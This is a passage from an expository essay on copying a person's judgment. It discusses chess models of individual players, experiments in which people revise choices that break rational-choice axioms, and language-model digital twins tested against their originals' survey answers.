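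The two reviewers disagree mainly about papers that are rigorous but unoriginal, or original but sloppy. A builder who wants to know whose policy a model has learned should test it on such papers and compare its verdicts with the reviewer's rather than with the correct verdicts. It also helps to check whether the model predicts that reviewer better than models of other reviewers do.

This objection is serious for someone who wants a copy of a particular researcher because of that researcher's aims. Someone who only wants accurate verdicts can ignore it, and might be able to use equal weights instead of copying anyone.

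### Chess models that copy a player's mistakes

Chess researchers have made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They want to help players improve rather than copy them, and for that a model has to predict a player's mistakes as well as their good moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of human players at a given skill level. The usual measure is move-matching, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the person played. Maia's best score was just over 52%.

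In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained Maia further on the games of 400 individual amateurs, producing a separate model for each player. With enough games, the personal models matched about 4 to 5 percentage points more of a player's moves than the best version of Maia for that player. With only 1,000 games, they did worse than Maia, perhaps because they had learned chance patterns in a small sample.

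In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of games needed to copy a player. They started with Maia-2, a later version of Maia, and trained it further on many players with long records. To copy a new player, their system, Maia4All, finds the known players with the most similar style, starts from a blend of them and adjusts it to the new player's games. Twenty games were enough for a gain of nearly 2 points.

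Grandmasters have been harder to copy. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 twentieth-century champions and gained only half a point on average. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the strongest players usually choose nearly the best move, so a model of human habits has less to add.

| Study | Personal games used | General model | Personal model |
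|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues, amateurs | 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues, amateurs | 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues, amateurs | 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, amateurs | 20 | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Sogliuzzo and colleagues, champions | varies | 45.0% | 45.5% |

The studies used different positions, so only the figures within a row are comparable. None of the scores can get close to 100% because, as Tang and colleagues note, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. The table doesn't show how high a perfect copy would score. That depends on how often players repeat their own moves, which is hard to measure because they rarely see the same position twice after the opening.

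General models have also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, which is given a player's rating but nothing else about them, matches 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. That 5.5-point improvement is about as large as the gain from training on 40,000 of a player's own games, so a high move-matching score alone is weak evidence that a model has captured an individual.

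Identifying players from their moves provides stronger evidence. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unnamed player and guessed the player whose model matched the most moves. They were right 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% when they used only blunders, meaning moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The models had therefore learned mistakes characteristic of each player. However, part of what identifies a player is how they play the opening. When the researchers ignored the first 30 moves, counting both players' moves, the success rate fell to 55%, still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing.

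A difference of a few percentage points in the share of moves matched is enough for this because it adds up over many games. At about 40 moves a game, 100 games contain 4,000 moves. If the right model matches 55% of them and a wrong one 50%, the right model matches about 200 more, while chance typically shifts either total by only about 30.

A similar test with stronger players found a real but tiny individual signal. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite grandmasters using only their games against players outside the group, and measured the probability each model gave to the moves a player actually made. Each player's own model did better than the other seven. But compared with a general model of elite play, the personal models raised the probability of the actual move by less than 1% of its value, so a probability of 40% would rise to less than 40.4%.

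Hanna then had the models play one another and compared their openings with those the real players used against each other, in games that were not in the models' training data. Of the 40,320 ways to pair the eight models with the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match under one of Hanna's two main methods.

### Which version a chess model copies

A chess model gives every legal move a probability, so the same model can produce different versions of a player. If the builder samples moves according to those probabilities, the model plays like the typical self, blundering about as often as its predictions imply. If the builder always picks the most likely move, the result is closer to the averaged self, without the player's occasional lapses but with the habitual mistakes.

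Move-matching gives the highest score to a model that always picks the most likely move, but the probability measure that Hanna used does not. For the person who answers "yes" on 70% of days, a copy that gives "yes" a probability of 70% assigns the actual answers an average probability of 54%, using the geometric mean. A copy that is 95% sure of "yes" averages only 39%, because it gives the actual answer a probability of just 5% on the days when the person says "no". A builder who wants the typical self should therefore score the model's probabilities and not just its most likely answer.

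Sogliuzzo and colleagues also argue that move-matching penalizes natural variation. They compared the overall pattern of a model's moves with the champion's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Two sets of the same champion's games differed by 0.046 on average. The general model differed from the champion by 0.159 and the personal model by 0.141. When they added a limited search through possible continuations, the difference fell to 0.101, even though move-matching dropped from 45.5% to 26.3%. They warn that the search may have smoothed out the pattern without making the play more like the champion's. A model that gets about three in four moves wrong would also be a poor copy of someone's decisions, even if its general habits resembled theirs.

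Some of the researchers' other choices move the copy away from the typical self. Tang and colleagues left out positions in which either player had less than 30 seconds left, because decisions under extreme time pressure are noisy. That is sensible for studying style, but a player's ordinary games include such positions. When the models played one another, Hanna used a chess engine to discourage poor moves, which removed some of the grandmasters' errors while keeping their preferences. Among a model's five most likely moves, one that the engine rates a whole pawn worse than the best loses about 86% of its weight.

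These models also lack information about the player's sleep or mood. Their inputs describe only the position, the players' ratings and, in some cases, the recent moves. A copy might therefore make as many blunders in a month as the player does, but without clustering them on bad evenings as the player does. The identification tests wouldn't reveal this, because they count correct predictions over many games without checking whether errors come in runs.

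Chess models can keep one person's habits separate from everyone else's. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on games from thousands of players tend towards "mode-averaged behavior", which blurs individual styles and suppresses rare but effective strategies. Averaging one person's behavior across days could similarly suppress their occasional good ideas.

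### The reviewer's leniency

Suppose the reviewer of safety papers now scores each paper from 0 to 100. The reviewer gives friends' papers 10 points too many, and all scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical error is then about 18 points for a friend's paper (the square root of 10² + 15²) and 15 points for a stranger's.

A regression built on enough of the reviewer's scores removes the daily variation, so its error is close to zero for strangers' papers. Its error for friends' papers falls to 10 points and stays there however many scores the builder collects, because the reviewer makes the same mistake with every friend's paper. A model that draws from the reviewer's whole range of scores, as a chess model can draw from a player's range of moves, reproduces both the daily variation and the error for friends' papers.

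This assumes that the regression's cues include whether the author is a friend. If the builder leaves that cue out, and friendship is unrelated to the other cues, the formula can't favour friends. If friends wrote half of the papers, it instead gives every paper about 5 points too many. The omission makes the ranking fairer, but the formula no longer copies a preference that the reviewer really has.

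Michael Smith's idealized reviewer might drop the leniency toward friends as unjustified. The regression has no such step. It finds what the reviewer's past scores have in common, including the leniency. The reviewer might instead defend the extra points, perhaps because friends have explained their methods in person and earned some trust. Past scores can't show which the reviewer would do, since the reviewer gave them all before anyone raised the question.

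## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices

Suppose two companies each build an emulation of the reviewer, and both emulations reproduce every score the reviewer has ever given, including the extra points for friends. One emulation predicts that after ideal reflection the reviewer would drop the leniency, while the other predicts that the reviewer would defend it. The reviewer's past scores don't favour either prediction, because both emulations match them.

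A longer record might rule out one of the two, for instance if the reviewer happened to rethink the matter. But someone could build another pair that agree on the longer record and disagree about where further reflection would lead. The idealized self has always reflected more than the original, so, the argument goes, nothing the original does can show that an emulation of the idealized self is accurate.

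Whichever version of a person we want to predict, two formulas can fit all of the person's past judgments and still make different predictions. We can test predictions about the typical self against the score the person gives tomorrow, but we have no such test for the idealized self, because we can't observe what someone would conclude after a thousand years of reflection.

Economists who speak of what people "really" prefer face a similar objection. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's point that assuming such preferences is a problem if nobody can learn about them from behaviour. They respond by asking people to reflect a little more on their choices and seeing what they change. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. If they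 are right, an experimenter can observe how the original begins to move towards the idealized self.

### Rules that people accept and then break

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) examined whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice, which economists call axioms, regard this as a mistake. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They tested six axioms on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

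In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect what they earned. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. To test whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers mixed in six "control axioms", each the opposite of a real rule. Under the control for transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. About 10% accepted the control axioms.

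In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the axioms on them. Accepting an axiom didn't make participants more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

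| What participants did | Conflicts with an axiom (468) | Conflicts with a control axiom (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. They do not claim this about violations in general, because they chose questions that would produce many of them.

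### One violation and its repairs

An example from the experiment shows how much can remain unsettled after people revise their choices. The black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, the grey one a 40% chance of $6, and the white one a 20% chance of $7. Otherwise they pay nothing. A participant picks black when all three are on offer, but grey when choosing between only black and grey.

This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that taking away an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. White is plainly worse than black, and perhaps makes black look good by comparison. The participant now has several options:

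- They can pick grey both times, perhaps because they decide that white had misled them.
- They can pick black both times, perhaps because seeing all three options made them notice the bigger prize.
- They can give up the rule and keep both choices.
- They can keep both the rule and the choices that break it.

Grey pays $2.40 on average and black pays $2.00, so someone who cares only about the average should pick grey, but a person who likes having a chance at $10 isn't making an error by picking black. The rule requires the two choices to match and doesn't determine which lottery is better.

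Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 78% of conflicts. An emulation could therefore usually predict correctly that its original would become consistent, without containing any information about whether the original would settle on grey or black. Which one the original would settle on matters more to someone who wants to know what the idealized self prefers.

### Mistakes or deliberate choices

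Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite, and found good evidence of this for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original results with smaller effects. The negative findings about the other four axioms therefore rest only on data from the original participants.

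The evidence in those four cases varies in strength. The consistency axiom requires people to make the same choice when they face the same options again. Participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with it, about as often as for the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But only seven conflicts involved its opposite, too few for a useful comparison. The evidence against first-order stochastic dominance looks more substantial. This axiom requires people to choose a lottery if it offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of winning any given amount or more. Participants changed their choices in 29% of conflicts with it and in 44% of the 16 conflicts with its opposite.

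Stochastic dominance was also the axiom that the most people accepted at the start, at 90%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out. A person who refuses to revise a choice may therefore reject the rule or may not have followed the explanation. The difference matters to someone building an emulation, because an idealized self without reasoning errors would keep the choice in the first case and might well change it in the second.

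Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, made it easier for participants to see why they might want to break a rule. In one of their problems, a single random draw decides what three lotteries pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose B over A to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. For similar reasons, they might choose C over B and then A over C. These choices form a circle, which breaks transitivity, but the person had a reason for each one.

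If this person decides that the circle was a mistake, they can repair it by reversing any one of the three choices. Reversing the first makes A the favourite, the second B, and the third C. So three emulations could all match the person's original choices and predict that the person's preferences would become transitive on reflection, but each predict a different favourite.

Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people at the University of Bonn. They left out the control axioms, which might have made the real ones look attractive by contrast, and let participants revise all their choices instead of only the ones in conflict. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

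Much of this apparent reversal of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had already accepted the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

Both ways of counting can bias the result. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the people most likely to break a rule on purpose. Herweg and colleagues included them, but someone who declines to let a rule choose for them may just like making their own choices. If that person breaks the rule and then changes nothing, the violation counts as intentional. By Herweg and colleagues' figures, about 70% of the intentional violations came from people who had declined the rule at the start and never changed their minds about it. Some of these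 people surely meant to break it, and others may have clicked through the last stage without much thought.

### Consistency and better judgment

People may also revise their choices because they feel they ought to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms, which were rules designed to be unappealing, give some idea of how strong this pressure is. In a fifth of the cases where people's choices conflicted with a control axiom, they changed their choices to fit it.

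The pressure seems to have been at least as strong in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, which covered only the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another should keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. So at least for this axiom and this group, the researchers couldn't distinguish people correcting a mistake from people going along with whatever rule was on the screen.

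They also gave the online participants a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought led people to the axiom, one would expect the opposite pattern. But this is only one difficult axiom, and the better scorers may have been more willing to disagree with a rule they had accepted earlier.

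Fatigue can hide what people would decide if they thought about it. Laboratory participants left 31% of conflicts between a rule and their choices alone at their first opportunity to revise, and 40% at their last. That difference could be due to chance, but in a version with more conflicts to get through, the share rose from 33% to 65%. People must therefore have left some conflicts alone because they were tired, rather than because they had thought about it and wanted to keep both the rule and their choices.

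Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tried to reduce the pressure by never stating the rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement, and presented the same gamble in several forms, such as a two-stage tree and a list of final outcomes. They then showed students two of their own answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure.

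The returning students revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs of answers but only 1.9% of the consistent pairs, which the researchers had included as placebos. This suggests that being asked to think again doesn't make people change their answers at random. But the placebos can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a student who wanted to look consistent had no reason to change a consistent pair. Benjamin and colleagues also regret telling students that they had chosen one option "but in another question" had chosen the other, because the "but" hints at an error.

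Over the two sessions, the students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Violations didn't decline for one rule, which concerns whether a choice should depend on things that might have happened but didn't, such as a safe investment the student had passed up earlier. This is mild evidence that the students weren't just removing every difference they saw.

It is less clear that the students were approaching a settled view. They gave the same answer in both sessions 68.1% of the time before reconsidering and 72.2% of the time afterwards. Disagreements between the sessions therefore fell by only about an eighth, while inconsistencies fell by almost two thirds. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which explains part of the disagreement. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so disagreements still fell by only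 about a fifth.

In 46% of their explanations for revising a choice, students said they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues read both explanations as support for the rule that the two choices should match, and the second also as a sign that deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. The difference matters to someone building an emulation, because students who corrected a mistake did so by a standard they already had. Those whose wants changed may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have formed a new preference by answering the questions.

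Tasks with a right answer make it easier to see whether reflection helps. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) asked people in Grenoble to choose the cheapest of several petrol offers, with 111 participants in one experiment and 198 in another. Some sets included a decoy, an offer plainly worse than one of the others. Participants had 20 seconds and could change their choice at any time. The computer picked one of those seconds at random and paid them for the choice they held at that moment, which gave them a reason to choose quickly and then try to improve.

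In the first few seconds, people favoured the offer that looked good next to the decoy. In the first experiment, its lead reached about 25 percentage points, then fell to almost nothing by the end, mostly because people changed their minds. In the second, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. The lead persisted when the two good offers cost the same per litre, but then people lost nothing by choosing the favoured one, so there was no mistake to correct by thinking longer.

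This result is what we'd expect from Enoch's comparison with the watch, since more time brought people closer to a fact that didn't depend on them. It also makes it more plausible that people who revise their choice after seeing black, grey and white are correcting for a decoy. But there is no measure like price per litre for choosing between black and grey, so nobody can score that revision as right or wrong.

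### Errors that evidence can and can't reveal

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. People may misunderstand their options, fail to find the option that is best by their own standards, or judge by the wrong standards. An experimenter can show that someone has misunderstood an option, and can sometimes show that they missed the best one. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone's standards are wrong. If a person knows all the effects of sugary drinks on health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, an experimenter has no more facts to show them.

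The argument about the two companies is therefore weak against corrections of misreadings, because a builder can check those with the reviewer. It is much stronger against an emulation's report that the reviewer would come to care half as much about attacks after a century of thought, because the builder has no similar way to check that.

Bernheim and colleagues also compared three ways of finding choices that someone could improve. Their participants were cautious about small sums, taking the safer option 74% of the time in problems where a person who cared only about the average payoff would take it half the time. This raises the question of whether their caution was an error.

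The first method was to ask people to describe the lotteries. Those who did so correctly were slightly more cautious than those who didn't, choosing the safe option 75% of the time against 67%, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution. The second was to ask people how confident they were, on the theory that low confidence signals a poor choice. By that measure, lack of caution looked like the error. The third was to give people similar-looking problems that involved no risk and had a right answer. People made errors that resembled caution, which suggests that the caution in the risky problems was an error too.

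A builder who used these methods to remove a person's mistakes could end up with three idealized selves that had different attitudes to risk. Bernheim and colleagues attribute the conflict more to the methods than to the people. Participants often reported low confidence just because a lottery might turn out badly, and the resemblance in the third method mostly disappeared among people who had understood that there was no risk. So people may still have a settled attitude to risk, but a plausible method can give a wrong answer, and a builder who tried only that method wouldn't notice.

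What experimenters show participants also influences how they reconsider their choices. Benjamin and colleagues complain that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a neat rule but no reasons to break it, such as the wish to avoid regret. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom. Participants rated the argument against it as more convincing, although in one of the two problems most of them still chose in line with the axiom. Someone designing a reflection session makes many of the same decisions as someone designing an idealization procedure, on a smaller scale.

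The experiments also move people only a very short way toward the idealized self. Participants spent an hour or two on imaginary investments or lotteries worth a few dollars, whereas Railton's A+ knows everything. Benjamin and colleagues admit that choices made under somewhat better conditions may be no closer to the ones people would make under perfect conditions. A juror who has heard only the prosecution knows more than one who has heard nothing, but may be further from the verdict they would reach at the end of the trial. Benjamin and colleagues saw no sign of such reversals within a session, which is reassuring, but only about sessions of that length.

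### Forecasts of what the original will decide

A builder can still use experiments like these to catch a wrong emulation. The simplest way is to have the emulation predict how the original will revise a choice before the original does so. For the two companies, an experimenter could find pairs of papers of equal quality, one by a friend of the reviewer and one by a stranger. After the companies recorded their predictions, the experimenter would show the reviewer both scores and ask whether the difference made sense. If the reviewer dropped the leniency toward the friend at once, that would be evidence against the second company's emulation.

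The emulation's forecasts have to beat simple guesses. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, someone who knew nothing about the participants would have been right 47% of the time by always predicting that they would change their choices to fit the axiom. The emulation should also have to forecast what the original changes a choice to, such as grey or black, and when the original leaves a conflict unresolved. Digital twins are often more rational than their originals, and such a copy would predict too few unresolved conflicts. A natural benchmark is how well people's reconsidered answers match those they give when they reconsider again a few weeks later. The match was 78% for the Cornell students who faced the same sums.

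One person doesn't provide many revisions. A builder needs about 115 conflicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an emulation that is right 60% of the time from a guess that is right 47% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had an average of six opportunities to revise. The person being copied would need perhaps twenty such sessions, and would probably get better at avoiding conflicts, as the Cornell students did.

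Varying how long the original reflects would be more informative. The original could reconsider some questions for an hour, others for a weekend and a few for a month, with the emulation forecasting each answer. If the forecasts are right 80% of the time after an hour but 60% of the time after a month, nobody should trust the emulation's account of what the original would conclude after a thousand years. If accuracy stays at 80%, the builder has some reason to trust the forecasts for two months of reflection, or perhaps a year, but that is still far less reflection than the idealized self would have done.

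### Different routes to the same conclusion

If small errors accumulated at every step, the outcome of long reflection would be nearly impossible to predict. An emulation that got each step right 95% of the time, and never recovered from an error, would still be correct after ten steps in 60% of cases and after fifty steps in only 8%. Errors matter less if different lines of reflection lead to the same conclusion, so it is worth testing whether they do.

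The reviewer can first meet either the victims of an attack or the developers, but not both. An experimenter could, however, randomly assign 200 reviewers to one order or the other and compare their final decisions. If the two groups differed, a builder would know that order matters for people of this kind, but not how much it matters for this particular reviewer. If the groups' decisions were alike on average, some individuals might still have decided differently in the other order.

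Experiments should also use different ways of getting people to reconsider. Benjamin and colleagues put students through the same procedure twice, so any pressure towards a particular answer would have been present both times and could have produced some of the agreement. In a stricter test, one group would see a rule, another would read arguments on both sides, and a third would just get more time.

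A builder can run both orders on an emulation repeatedly, starting from the same saved state each time. If the results differ, the emulation has no single answer, whatever the original person would have done. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a language model might reach the same conclusion by every route by falling back on conventional opinions, which only a comparison with people could reveal.

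### Asking the original at each step

The remaining check is to let the original person decide whether each change is an improvement. Someone who has been talked into a view will usually approve of it, so the experimenter could also ask beforehand whether the person wants to be open to this sort of influence, then offer to restore their old answer a week later. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a similar offer for future experiments, as another kind of placebo.

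The answers may not agree. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants approved of the axioms in advance, and in over a third of conflicts they stood by both the axiom and the choices that broke it. The reviewer might likewise agree that meeting victims is a good way to learn about attacks, then dislike how the meetings changed their own judgment. A builder should report this as a disagreement between the reviewer before and the reviewer after, because the experiment doesn't establish whose judgment should take precedence.

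This check also takes up the original's time. An emulation that thinks 100 times faster than its original completes a year of reflection in under four days, but the original needs a year to follow it. The builder then has to pause the emulation until the original catches up or let it continue without approval.

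## Language-model copies tested against their originals' survey answers

Comparing a copy's present answers with the original person's takes minutes, while checking every step of a long reflection with that person would take years. Researchers have compared present answers on a large scale using digital twins, which are language-model copies of real people. The twins' instructions usually don't mention tired days, best days or further reflection, so these tests show which version of a person a copy resembles when nobody has specified one.

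### How researchers build and score a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They then made a "twin" of each person by giving a language model the interview transcript and telling it to imitate that person. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The first version of the study reported that twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

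For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 2,058 Americans over several weeks and published the data. The roughly 500 questions covered background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The researchers put each person's answers into the language model's prompt as text, except for the answers to 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on biased judgment. Participants answered those 88 questions again in the final session.

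The score for each answer is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with that distance first divided by the length of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. On average, the twins scored 71.7%. People's second answers scored 81.7% against their first, so the twins' score was about 88% of the people's own.

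Dividing a copy's score by the person's own consistency is meant to be fair to the copy, which shouldn't be expected to match the person more closely than the person's own answers match each other. But the resulting percentage is easy to misread. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the human figure. Scores can also exceed 100%. In the earlier example of someone who says "yes" on 70% of days, a copy that always says "yes" would score 121%. A score of 100% could come from a perfect copy of the typical self or a mediocre copy of the averaged self.

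### Twins in new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Each participant's twin was a language model given that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and again with no personal information.

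| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Mean correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated across people for each outcome, improved. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that when two people differ, their twins differ in the same direction about 56% of the time.

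Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic copies answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Both kinds of copy are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

Twins also resembled one another too much, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to their originals' answers.

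The data was part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records plus up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and participants' actual answers stayed below 0.29. Someone's scores on 19 personality tests may contain little information about whether they would share a particular news story.

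Better data and a newer model help with some questions. In the revised version of their study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it both interviews and survey answers. These twins matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. Demographic copies matched 60.4%, and the people themselves matched 79.5% when they answered again two weeks later. The twins agreed with their originals more often than with a simulation that had no personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues had found the reverse. The questions were also closer to the data the twins were given. Park and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

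### Answers better than the original's

According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a useful twin should reproduce a person's characteristic gaps in knowledge and limits of reasoning, which amounts to copying the typical self. Most of the evidence shows that twins differ from the typical self in the same direction.

Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning either a high or a low number. That number influenced people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another task, the best strategy was to bet on the more likely outcome every time. All the twins did so, compared with about 30% of people. A third question described a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of killing those who take it. About 45% of people and 4% of twins refused the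 vaccine.

Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in their new studies. Twins typically gave perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they weren't drawn to an option by a decoy placed next to it. Famous experiments were an exception. Twins showed no preference for the default option in a new test of that bias, but they showed a strong one in a classic version, whose published result was probably in the model's training data. A builder who tests a twin only on textbook biases could therefore conclude that it makes human mistakes, when it is only repeating published results.

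Twins also seem to give more socially desirable answers. They were more likely than their originals to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok, which is hard to describe as greater rationality because becoming better informed wouldn't change how many hours someone spent on TikTok last week.

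Other models give different mixtures of human and correct answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build twins of the same people and looked for the 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had tested. The twins reproduced 5 to 11 of them, depending on the model. Zhang and Ma suspect that training models to give helpful, correct answers suppresses intuitive ones, but they haven't ruled out other explanations.

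Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, then showed them and their language-model twins real advertisements. The homeowners' explanations relied more on quick, intuitive reactions, while the twins' relied more on deliberation, especially for images and videos. This difference accounted for only some of the twins' errors. Others occurred when a question fell far outside what the interview had covered.

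More personal data doesn't seem to reduce excess rationality in language-model copies. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which simulated answers differ from real ones, such as too little variety and exaggerated links between opinions. Adding interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of these differences. The eighth, excess rationality in economic games played for real money, didn't improve.

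### Stable signal and noise

A twin's errors matter less if the person would have answered those questions differently a week later anyway. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how often this happens by splitting each answer into parts. In an invented example, the reviewer of safety papers rates agreement with four statements from 0 to 100, and again a month later.

| Statement | Everyone's average | Reviewer's first answer | Reviewer's second answer | Stable difference from average | Part shared by all questions | Part specific to this question | Noise in first answer |
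|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy jazz | 50 | 81 | 69 | +25 | +5 | +20 | +6 |
| I trust doctors | 70 | 56 | 64 | −10 | +5 | −15 | −4 |
| Taxes should rise | 30 | 32 | 48 | +10 | +5 | +5 | −8 |
| I plan ahead | 60 | 61 | 49 | −5 | +5 | −10 | +6 |

The reviewer's two answers about jazz average 75, 25 points above everyone's average. Across all four questions, the reviewer's stable differences average +5, so 5 of those points reflect the reviewer's tendency to give slightly high answers, and the other 20 are specific to jazz. The first jazz answer was also 6 points above the reviewer's own jazz average, and that difference is noise. With only two answers the split is rough, but a statistical model can estimate the size of each part across thousands of people.

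A copy that gives everyone's average answer contains no information about the reviewer. Its errors on the first set of answers are 31, 14, 2 and 1, which average 12 points. The reviewer's second answers differ from the first by 12, 8, 16 and 12, which also average 12. By the usual score, this copy therefore reaches 100% of the reviewer's own consistency.

When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 test, predicting each person's answers from the average of other participants' answers reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%. The average answer also beat the language model in the other three datasets they examined. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a twin has captured a particular person. Twins can still be useful for questions that nobody has answered yet, because no average is available for those.

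To find out what the twins missed, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in how people's answers differed from the average, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the stable share, and the other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions. Twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer recovered only 58% of it because that answer contains noise too.

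These figures also give a benchmark for each version of a person, because the stable share determines each kind of copy's expected error if noise is independent from one occasion to the next. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors, scaled so that predicting everyone's average answer has an error of 1.

| Prediction of one answer | Typical error | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average answer | 1.00 | |
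| Present twin, after the best statistical rescaling | 0.97 | √(1 − 0.053) |
| Perfect copy of the typical self, or the person's own other answer | 0.88 | √(2 × 0.388) |
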